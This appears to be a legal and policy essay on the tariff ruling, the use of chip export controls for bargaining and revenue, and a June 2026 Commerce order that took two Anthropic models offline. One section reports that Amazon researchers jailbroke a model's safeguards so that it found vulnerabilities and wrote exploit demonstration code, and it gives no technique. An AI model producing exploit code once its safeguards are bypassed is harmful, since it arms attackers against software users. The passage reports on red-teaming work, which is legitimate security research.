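Gorsuch and Barrett also disagreed with each other about how clear Congress has to be. Gorsuch wants Congress to grant extraordinary powers expressly, and argues that judges have long required this. In one of his examples, an English case from 1786, Parliament had given a company of knife makers a general power to regulate its members, and the company used it to seize one man's badly made forks. The judges ruled that the company could not take people's goods unless Parliament had expressly said so. Barrett sees the doctrine as part of reading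 a law sensibly in context, so she can accept less obvious clues. In the tariff case, she found that the clues pointed against the government.

### The dissents

Kavanaugh's dissent is strongest on what IEEPA's words meant in 1977. Nixon had announced his surcharge in a prime-time address, and courts had upheld it in *Yoshida* and approved President Ford's oil fees under similar wording in *Algonquin*. Kavanaugh asked why Congress, if it wanted to keep tariffs out of IEEPA, reused words that a court had just read to include them. The majority's reply, that one lower-court opinion does not settle what a word means, is legally sound, but it does not really explain why Congress kept such doubtful wording.

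He also thought it odd that, under the majority's reading, a president may block every import from China but may not charge a $1 tariff on any of them. This is uncomfortable for anyone worried about abuse of emergency powers, because the Court took away a milder measure and left a harsher one in place. But a total ban on Chinese goods would hurt the president too, since it would empty shops within weeks and bring in no revenue. A tariff is easier to keep in place because people can tolerate it more easily.

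Justice Thomas joined this dissent and added one of his own. He argued that the Constitution restricts delegation by Congress only for rules that take away life, liberty or property. He does not think taxes on imports are such rules, so in his view Congress could give the president the whole tariff power without limits.

Kavanaugh predicted that the decision would not greatly restrict future tariffs, because the president had merely "checked the wrong statutory box" and could use other laws. Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* reports that Trump did so almost at once, replacing the tariffs the Court had struck down with a temporary surcharge under Section 122 and then with tariffs under Section 301 of the same act.

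### What the Court did not decide

The importers had also argued that trade deficits were not an "unusual and extraordinary threat", an argument Kavanaugh called "insubstantial". The majority did not discuss it or rule on the government's claim that no court may review a declaration of emergency. The drug and trade emergencies might therefore be valid, and a president could still use them for measures other than tariffs.

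The justices also did not decide how far the president may go with the powers that IEEPA does name, such as blocking or prohibiting transactions. Roberts wrote that the Court was not trying to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. Kagan remarked that quotas and quarantines would fit the Act well, and Kavanaugh treated it as undisputed that a president may impose quotas and embargoes. The ruling leaves open whether a president may ban all trade with a friendly country over a political quarrel.

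The majority also did not take up the importers' argument that the president could not use IEEPA for trade deficits because Section 122 already dealt with them. This resembles the "authority-matching" idea, under which a specific law should displace a broad one. Kagan came close to accepting the argument when she wrote that the government's reading would make the limits in other tariff laws pointless.

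### The money and the refunds

The government collected about $166 billion in IEEPA tariffs from about 330,000 importers, according to Money Talks News' *Importers Have Been Refunded Most of $166 Billion in Unlawful Tariffs*. Other totals range from about $160 billion to more than $200 billion. Some of the difference comes from estimates, such as the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection of up to $175 billion in refunds, reported in Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). The highest figures probably include tariffs under other laws. *Corporate America Is Raking In Billions In Trump Tariff Refunds* (Moran, 2026) cites an Atlanta Fed analysis that puts the IEEPA refunds at roughly 63% of customs receipts for 2025. If $166 billion is 63%, customs receipts that year were about $263 billion, and the courts had no reason to order refunds of the rest.

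The Supreme Court did not mention refunds in its ruling. The Court of International Trade ordered them (Braumiller Law Group's *CAPE Phase 3 Set For October 6 After Data-Validation Delay* (2026)). The customs agency opened a claims system on 20 April and made the first payments around 11 May. By the end of July it had paid back about $100 billion of the $166 billion it owed (ABC News' *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds* (2026)). By 2 October it had sent about $126 billion to the Treasury for payment. These sums include interest, so importers have recovered a slightly smaller share of the original duties than it appears.

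The remaining money is harder to get. Customs officials make a final calculation of the duty some time after goods arrive, and the agency says it cannot reopen old calculations without a court order. In July the trade court ordered it to reopen them in more than 3,700 pending cases, and the agency began processing those refunds on 6 October.

Importers who have not sued are in a weaker position. On 8 October a judge let them proceed together as a class. But the government is appealing against an earlier order that covered all importers, and argues that it owes refunds on these older shipments only to companies that brought their own cases. National Law Review's *IEEPA Refund Litigation Continues as Importers Consider Individual CIT Filings* warns that the two-year period for filing new lawsuits may start to expire in February 2027.

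The refunds go to whoever paid the customs bill. Walmart reported receiving about $2.9 billion. Shoppers who paid higher prices get nothing from the government, although researchers at Harvard Business School estimate that consumers bore up to 43% of the tariffs' cost in the first seven months. Some companies have promised lower prices, and FedEx and UPS say they are passing refunds on to the customers whose tariffs they paid. Home Depot used $685 million of its $730 million refund to offset the cost of its merchandise, which helped its profit margins. Shoppers have sued Costco, Amazon and others for a share, but it is difficult to prove how much of a price was due to a tariff.

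### What the ruling means for a stop power in plain words

The importers won because IEEPA does not mention tariffs. If Congress passed a law that let a cabinet secretary "order a developer to suspend the training of an AI system", a government could use it to suspend training without straining the meaning of any word. The reasoning in all three main opinions would support that use, since Roberts would have the clear authorisation he required, and Kagan and Kavanaugh could rely on the text. A legislature that wants a usable stop power should name it, but doing so removes the argument that won the case for the importers.

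*Learning Resources* would still offer some protection against new kinds of measures. If officials let a company resume training only if it pays the Treasury, the company could argue that a power to stop training does not include a power to charge for it, just as a power to ban imports does not include a power to tax them. The argument is weaker against conditions that raise no money, such as an order to change a model's outputs or cut off certain customers. Those orders look much more like a milder form of prohibition, and the majority objected to tariffs because they were not a form of prohibition.

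The decision offers much less protection against drift in the trigger or the purpose. If a secretary had to find a "serious threat to national security" before stopping a training run, a company could argue that the threat was invented or that the real aim was to punish it. The Supreme Court left such questions unanswered for the tariffs, and judges have usually been unwilling to second-guess presidents on them. Clearer limits, such as a 60-day limit or a required hearing, would probably help more, because judges can check whether an official followed them far more easily than they can check whether a danger is real.

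A domestic power to stop AI training could face stricter review than IEEPA in one respect. If a government based it on a vague law about business in the United States, the six justices who applied the major questions doctrine in *Nebraska* might well apply it again. Thomas's view could also matter, because a rule that stops an American company from using its own computers affects its property. The government would have an incentive to present a stop order as a matter of foreign policy or national security, where the doctrine has less support on the Court.

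Winning in court would also help an AI company less than it helped the importers. Most importers are getting their money back with interest, which undoes much of the harm. A company that wins its case 384 days after an order to stop training would have lost more than a year to its competitors, and a refund would not restore its position. To avoid that, it would need a judge to suspend the order early. In the tariff cases, judges ruled against the government within four months but left the tariffs in place during the appeals.

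## Chip export controls used for trade bargaining and revenue

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, as Chief Justice Roberts pointed out when he ruled against the IEEPA tariffs. By then the government had arranged to take 15%, and later 25%, of the value of certain AI chips that Nvidia sold to China. It could ask for the money because Nvidia needed an export licence, which officials could refuse. Since 2018 presidents have also offered to lift or suspend export restrictions in trade talks with China.

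### How export controls lost their expiry date

Congress gave the president power to control exports of military equipment in 1940 and civilian goods in 1942. After World War II, Congress kept renewing this power for limited periods, at first to stop foreign buyers from driving up the price of scarce American goods. The Export Control Act of 1949 added foreign policy and national security as purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

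From the 1970s Congress often let the export control law lapse, and presidents kept the rules in force under TWEA and later IEEPA. The longest gap ran from 1994 to 2018, interrupted only by a ten-month renewal of the old law that ended in August 2001. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* describes how presidents renewed the emergency by annual notice. The emergency was, in effect, the law's expiry, and the expiry date had little force while the president could use another power instead.

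The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which now governs exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses, ended this arrangement. The act has no expiry date, which suits a lasting need, but Congress gave up its regular chance to rewrite the law, and a president can veto any later attempt to narrow it.

ECRA's statement of policy allows export controls "only to the extent necessary" for listed purposes. These include furthering U.S. foreign policy and restricting items that would add significantly to another country's military potential. The Congressional Research Service notes that ECRA is the first export control law to expressly treat economic security as part of national security.

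### How licences and listings work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. Most exports need no licence, and in 2019 only 0.4% by value did. When one is necessary, the procedure is as follows:

1. The exporter checks whether the product is on the department's control list and whether that entry requires a licence for the destination. A military use or a suspect buyer can trigger the requirement even for an unlisted product.
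2. Within nine days of registering an application, the bureau must act on it, for instance by approving it, refusing it or sending it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application.
3. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. If one of them stays silent, the bureau assumes it has no objection.
4. Disagreements go up through three committees and can reach the president. The committees must finish within 90 days of registration, but the president has no deadline.

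In 2019 the bureau approved about 85% of nearly 33,000 applications to export goods and refused about 1%. It returned most of the rest because they were incomplete or the exporter did not need a licence. Exporters also tend not to apply when they expect a refusal, so the bureau can discourage applications for a product by publishing a "presumption of denial" and encourage them by switching to "case-by-case review". It can change the policy in either direction without a vote in Congress.

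An Entity listing requires a licence for exports to a named foreign company, even if the company has broken no law. A denial order is harsher and punishes a violation by cutting the company off from American goods and technology. The department can also use an is-informed letter to tell one company that it now needs an export licence, without public rulemaking. It used one against Anthropic in June 2026. ECRA exempts even general rules from the usual requirement to ask for public comment first.

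Some of this discretion is sensible, because smugglers could exploit the delay caused by a long public consultation. But the discretion that lets officials impose a restriction in a day also makes it easy for them to trade that restriction away.

### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, agreed in March 2017 to pay $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and lying to investigators. In April 2018 the U.S. Department of Commerce imposed a denial order on ZTE for making further false statements, according to the department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). ZTE had promised to discipline the employees responsible but had paid them bonuses instead (Thompson Hine, 2018). The order barred ZTE from buying American parts for seven years, and within weeks the company had stopped its main operations.

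On 13 May 2018, Trump tweeted that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business because "Too many jobs in China lost" (Trump 2018, *Tweets of May 13, 2018*). Days later he said nothing had happened with ZTE "except as it pertains to the larger trade deal", VOA Cambodia reported.

The administration reached a settlement with ZTE on 7 June over strong objections in Congress (Phelps, *White House strikes deal with Chinese company ZTE, despite lawmaker objections*, 2018). ZTE had to replace its management and accept American oversight. The Commerce Department lifted its ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow, which the government could take if ZTE broke the rules again (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018).

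Taken alone, the settlement looks like ordinary law enforcement. Its terms were severe, and regulators often accept a large fine and new management instead of destroying a company. But the president's reasons were unusual, because he cited Chinese jobs and a trade deal, which had nothing to do with ZTE's violations.

In May 2019 the department placed Huawei, a larger Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List. The government had accused Huawei of violating sanctions on Iran and was also trying to keep its equipment out of 5G networks around the world. Later that month, Trump said a trade deal might include Huawei. In June, after meeting Xi in Osaka, he said American companies could sell it some equipment. But Huawei stayed on the list, and in 2020 the department tightened the restrictions. A government that talks about trading away a restriction may still keep it, but the talk gives the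 other side a reason to keep asking.

### The affiliates rule and the truce with China

For years, a listed Chinese company could avoid some restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with the affiliates rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), the rule automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company of which listed companies together own at least half, a test the bureau modelled on the one the Treasury uses for sanctions.

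The rule applied for about six weeks. On 30 October 2025 the United States and China agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States suspended the rule, and China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026.

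The rule did not return. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, and in November the bureau extended the suspension to the same date. The bureau gave no substantive reason, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes, and did not consider the public comments it had received. Unless the bureau acts again, the rule will return when the truce expires.

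The suspension was fairly clearly a bargaining concession, because its dates match those of the truce and the risk of subsidiaries passing on sensitive technology did not fall for that period. The best defence of the exchange is that rare earths also matter to national security. The United States needs them for missiles and fighter aircraft, among other things, and China had shown it was willing to cut off the supply. On that view, the administration gave up one security measure to remove a more urgent threat.

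### A share of the price of a chip

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to be weak enough to comply with earlier export rules. In August Trump announced that the government would allow the sales and take 15% of the revenue. In December he agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

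The first obstacle to such payments is the Constitution's rule that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was a percentage of the cargo's value, which had little to do with what the harbour services cost. A 15% share of revenue has the same problem. The government could reply that Nvidia agreed to pay, but that argument is weak if the company could not sell without agreeing. A stronger argument is that a chip shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan to China is not an export "from any State".

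ECRA also bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, according to the text on GovInfo. If officials grant a licence only because the company has promised a share of later sales, that payment is plainly connected with the application, even though a government lawyer might say the share is not a fee for considering the application.

No one seems likely to bring these arguments to court. Nvidia would rather keep 85% of the revenue than have no sales, and a member of the public who simply dislikes the deal would probably lack standing to sue, just as El Paso County lacked standing to challenge the border wall.

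For the H200, the administration used a tariff instead. On 13 January 2026 the bureau moved the chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The new rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test each product before export. The next day Trump used Section 232 to put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips not meant for the American supply chain. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC therefore has to ship the chips to the United States, where customs officers collect the tariff before they go on to China (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*).

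This avoids the most obvious legal objections. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, the courts have read Section 232 broadly, and a customs duty is not a licence fee. But the chips enter the country only because the export rule requires it, and they soon leave again. These imports exist mainly so that the government can test and tax them, and they do not threaten national security. A court willing to consider the whole arrangement could conclude that the duty is a tax on exports.

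Nvidia's latest sales give an idea of the sums. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from its Hopper generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Hopper includes the H200 and the H20, and Nvidia did not publish separate figures. Suppose for simplicity that all the chips had fallen under one arrangement or the other:

| | H20 arrangement | H200 arrangement |
|---|---|---|
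| Method | Share of sales revenue | Tariff on import into the United States |
| Rate | 15% | 25% |
| Due on $2.4 billion | $360 million | $600 million |

The tariff could bring in less than the table shows because it applies to the value declared at the border, which may be lower than the final price. If the importer declared 80% of the final price, the duty would be 25% of $1.92 billion, or $480 million. The timing could also differ, because the importer owes the duty when a chip enters the United States, possibly months before Nvidia records the sale.

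### How many chips reached China

By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The main obstacle was now the Chinese government, which wanted companies to use Chinese chips and reviewed each H200 purchase separately. ByteDance and Tencent eventually received roughly 10,000 H200s each and had to keep most of the other chips the US had allowed them to buy outside mainland China, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

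Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold all of them in the October quarter for $2.4 billion, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of those chips as sales in that quarter, or the estimate is too high.

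On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The tariff could raise little or no further money from Nvidia's sales to China unless the company resumed shipments.

### A security tool sold off, or leverage well used?

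Critics of the payments can argue that a 25% tariff does not make an H200 less dangerous if the chip would significantly strengthen the Chinese military. If it would not, the government has much less reason under ECRA to restrict it. Raising money is not among the purposes the act lists.

The administration would answer that the danger is a matter of degree. Besides testing, its rule requires checks on buyers and limits shipments to China to half the number of chips sold for use in the United States. Officials also worried that a complete ban was helping Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers by leaving them the whole market. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in January 2026 that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

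These are serious arguments for allowing some sales, but they do not justify the charge. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, a 25% tariff undermines it by making Nvidia's chips more expensive than Huawei's. The best argument for the charge is that it is fair for taxpayers to get a share of profits that Nvidia can earn only because the government made an exception for it.

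The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve licences. Its approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and by November both companies were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. This does not prove that money influenced the decisions, because Nvidia had lobbied for months and officials may have believed the sales were safe.

Using the controls as leverage is easier to defend than the payments, because American law has listed foreign policy among the controls' purposes since 1949. Much of the bargaining with China therefore fits the broad wording of the statute, even if it undermines the claim that each restriction is necessary for security. The payments are a clearer case of function creep. Congress granted a power to withhold dangerous goods, and the administration used it to raise revenue, although ECRA forbids licence fees.

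### The push in Congress for tighter rules

In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill after the White House opposed it. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block individual chip sales, as it can block major arms deals. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, endorsed a post claiming the bill was meant to limit Trump's authority.

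Support grew in autumn 2026 because of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that critics accused of helping restricted chips reach China. US intelligence officials reportedly believed that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that China rejected the spying claims. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November.

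A week earlier, the department had issued a rule against another way around the controls, in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre installed earlier, if the centre starts renting them to such a company. The department can now use a system that Congress built to control shipments of goods to decide who may use computers already in place, including for training AI.

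Lawmakers meanwhile attached three bills to the 2027 defence bill:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200. The ban would last at least 18 months according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, though Lau and colleagues describe the November version as permanent.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips after export.
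- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and extend American controls to their companies if they refused.

The strongest warning against these bills comes from 1998, when Congress used a defence bill to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. A former congressman who voted for that change argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that chip controls are having the same effect. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But China was promoting its own chips even while the H200 was available, so looser American rules might not have slowed Huawei much.

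According to Eastland, the last committee chairman who had to approve the bills agreed on 3 December to include them in the defence bill. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century. If it becomes law with the AI OVERWATCH Act in it, the president will no longer be able to offer China Blackwell chips in a trade deal while the ban lasts.

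## The June 2026 export-control order that shut off two AI models

Until June 2026, export controls affected the AI industry almost entirely through chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to restrict access to AI models for the first time. It told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, and the department did not fully withdraw the requirement until 30 June.

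### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and blocked a wide range of requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The government had helped test Fable before the release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved it.

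The is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company must apply for an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

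The order did not apply to US citizens, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the requirement for Mythos, but only for organisations on a list attached to his letter and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining restrictions on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

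### How serious was the flaw?

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic responded.

According to the government, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, said the flaw gave access to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

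Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow flaw for which the government had provided only verbal evidence, and argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. After two weeks of joint review with the government and Amazon, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that every model the company tested, including several older and weaker ones, could also produce the demonstration code. More than 80 security executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, arguing that the order mainly deprived defenders of a useful tool.

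Anthropic ran those comparisons and had an interest in the result. But the government's evidence also looks weak. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, the researchers' assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

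Part of the dispute is about what should count as a danger. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes an incremental-risk test, under which officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not, from a capability test, under which they act whenever a model has a sensitive capability, even if rival models have it too. Anthropic's defence works only under the incremental-risk test. There is a serious argument for the capability test, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. But officials did not apply that test consistently, since comparable models from other companies stayed on sale.

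### Two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was ECRA's section 4817(b)(1), on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. It works in two steps:

1. The president leads a process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The process must include a period for public comment.
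2. Commerce then controls exports of the technologies identified in this way. It may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", in the words of the US Code's *Sec. 4817*.

The second step helps the government, because Congress clearly expected Commerce to send letters of this kind. But because of the first step, Lutnick could impose interim controls on the models under the section only if the interagency process had already identified them or a category that included them.

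The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. It lets the department require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including US Persons Activities Controls* (2024) explains that the department created the rule in January 2021.

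Lutnick applied this rule to every foreign national, so a nurse in Toronto needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the order.

The best argument for such a broad order is that internet users can hide where they are. A Chinese agency could evade a ban limited to a few countries by opening an account through a front company in Singapore. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for finding a risk. The argument about location is reasonably strong for Fable, which anyone could sign up for, but much weaker for Mythos, because Anthropic had chosen that model's users itself and knew who they were. Lutnick exempted some of them two weeks later, which suggests that he could have done so at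 the start.

### When is using a model an export?

An export normally leaves the country, but American law also recognises a "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States. If a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a visiting German engineer, the law treats this as an export to Germany.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what the exported item could be when the product is an AI model. The clearest candidate is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. But Fable's users never receive the weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls, so a restriction on weights would affect some of the company's foreign employees and almost none of its customers.

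The regulations might also cover the model's answers. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That theory could justify controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves, including their use for translating a letter or summarising a contract.

The remaining possibility is that access to a running model is itself an export, and here the order went against the department's own earlier advice. Three opinions, which Mayer Brown notes were still on the department's website in June, dealt with cloud computing:

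- In 2009 the department decided that supplying computing power over the internet was not subject to the regulations.
- In 2011 it advised that a foreign national could maintain a cloud company's servers without receiving a deemed export of the customers' data, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*.
- In 2014 it confirmed that letting customers use controlled software on a provider's servers, without downloading it, does not export the software to them, as DeButts (2014) explains.

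In a 2016 rule, the department added that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Congress, too, seemed to think that the law did not cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote his letter. It is weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. Still, both the bill and the three opinions suggest that existing law did not cover remote use.

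The government's best reply is that a powerful model differs from ordinary cloud software. Someone abroad who questions a capable model may get working attack code, which crosses the border just as an emailed file would. A foreign laboratory can also collect a huge number of answers and train its own model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough access lets a rival copy much of what a model can do, providing that access starts to resemble a transfer of technology.

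The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but exempts object code, the version a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work back from object code to source code with great effort. By that logic, the possibility of distillation does not turn each conversation with a model into an export. The government's argument is a good reason for Congress to write a rule on access to models, but it stretches the rule that existed in June. After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February, judges might well have wanted clearer wording, although the justices disagreed about how clear a law on foreign affairs has to be.

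### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments that review licence applications do not have to agree formally to an is-informed letter. Commerce could therefore cut off users worldwide with less formal review than it might need to license a single customer. Other senior officials took part informally, including the treasury secretary and the national cyber director, who were involved in the calls with Anthropic before the letter went out.

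On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had completed the process for identifying emerging technologies, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other models had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. The public record behind a regulation would normally include answers to questions like these, but members of Congress had to ask for them after the models were already offline.

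Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable. It sued in Washington on 23 June. The company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. No judge ruled in that case on whether using a model remotely is an export, so the department can make the same claim again.

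A short order is difficult to test in court because a final ruling can take months, as it did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in late February and early March, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A judge temporarily blocked the designation but did not give her final ruling until August. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that she found the measures "illegal and baseless". At that speed, a final ruling on the export order would have come months after the government lifted it.

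### The terms of release

Anthropic trained an additional filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before. If the flaw was as serious as officials believed, the filter was a reasonable remedy, and the order led to it in less than three weeks.

The settlement went beyond the flaw. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The third is the most significant because a flaw in one model's safeguards led to an agreement about models that did not yet exist.

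Anthropic announced more detailed promises the same day. It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic presented the rest as its own proposal, so it is unclear how much the government demanded. But computing power is expensive, and Anthropic was not in a strong position to refuse while its main product was offline.

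Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The 26 June letter had already reserved his right to change the list of approved Mythos users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

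The effects also reached OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. On 26 June the company announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", CNA reported.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. OpenAI may have cooperated for its own reasons, and it described the arrangement as short-term. But two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a company that declined a request. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied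 that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Scoring the order for drift

| Measure | What the law provided for | What happened | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item, or a technology identified by several agencies | A report of a flaw in one model's safeguards | Moderate |
| Target | Military-intelligence agencies in named countries | All foreign nationals, and in practice Americans too | Large |
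| Instrument | A licence to export goods, software or technical information | A licence to let people use a model on a company's servers | Large |
| Duration | Interim controls with no fixed end | 18 days | Small |
| Purpose | Keeping technology from hostile armed forces | The same, plus commitments on future models | Moderate and disputed |

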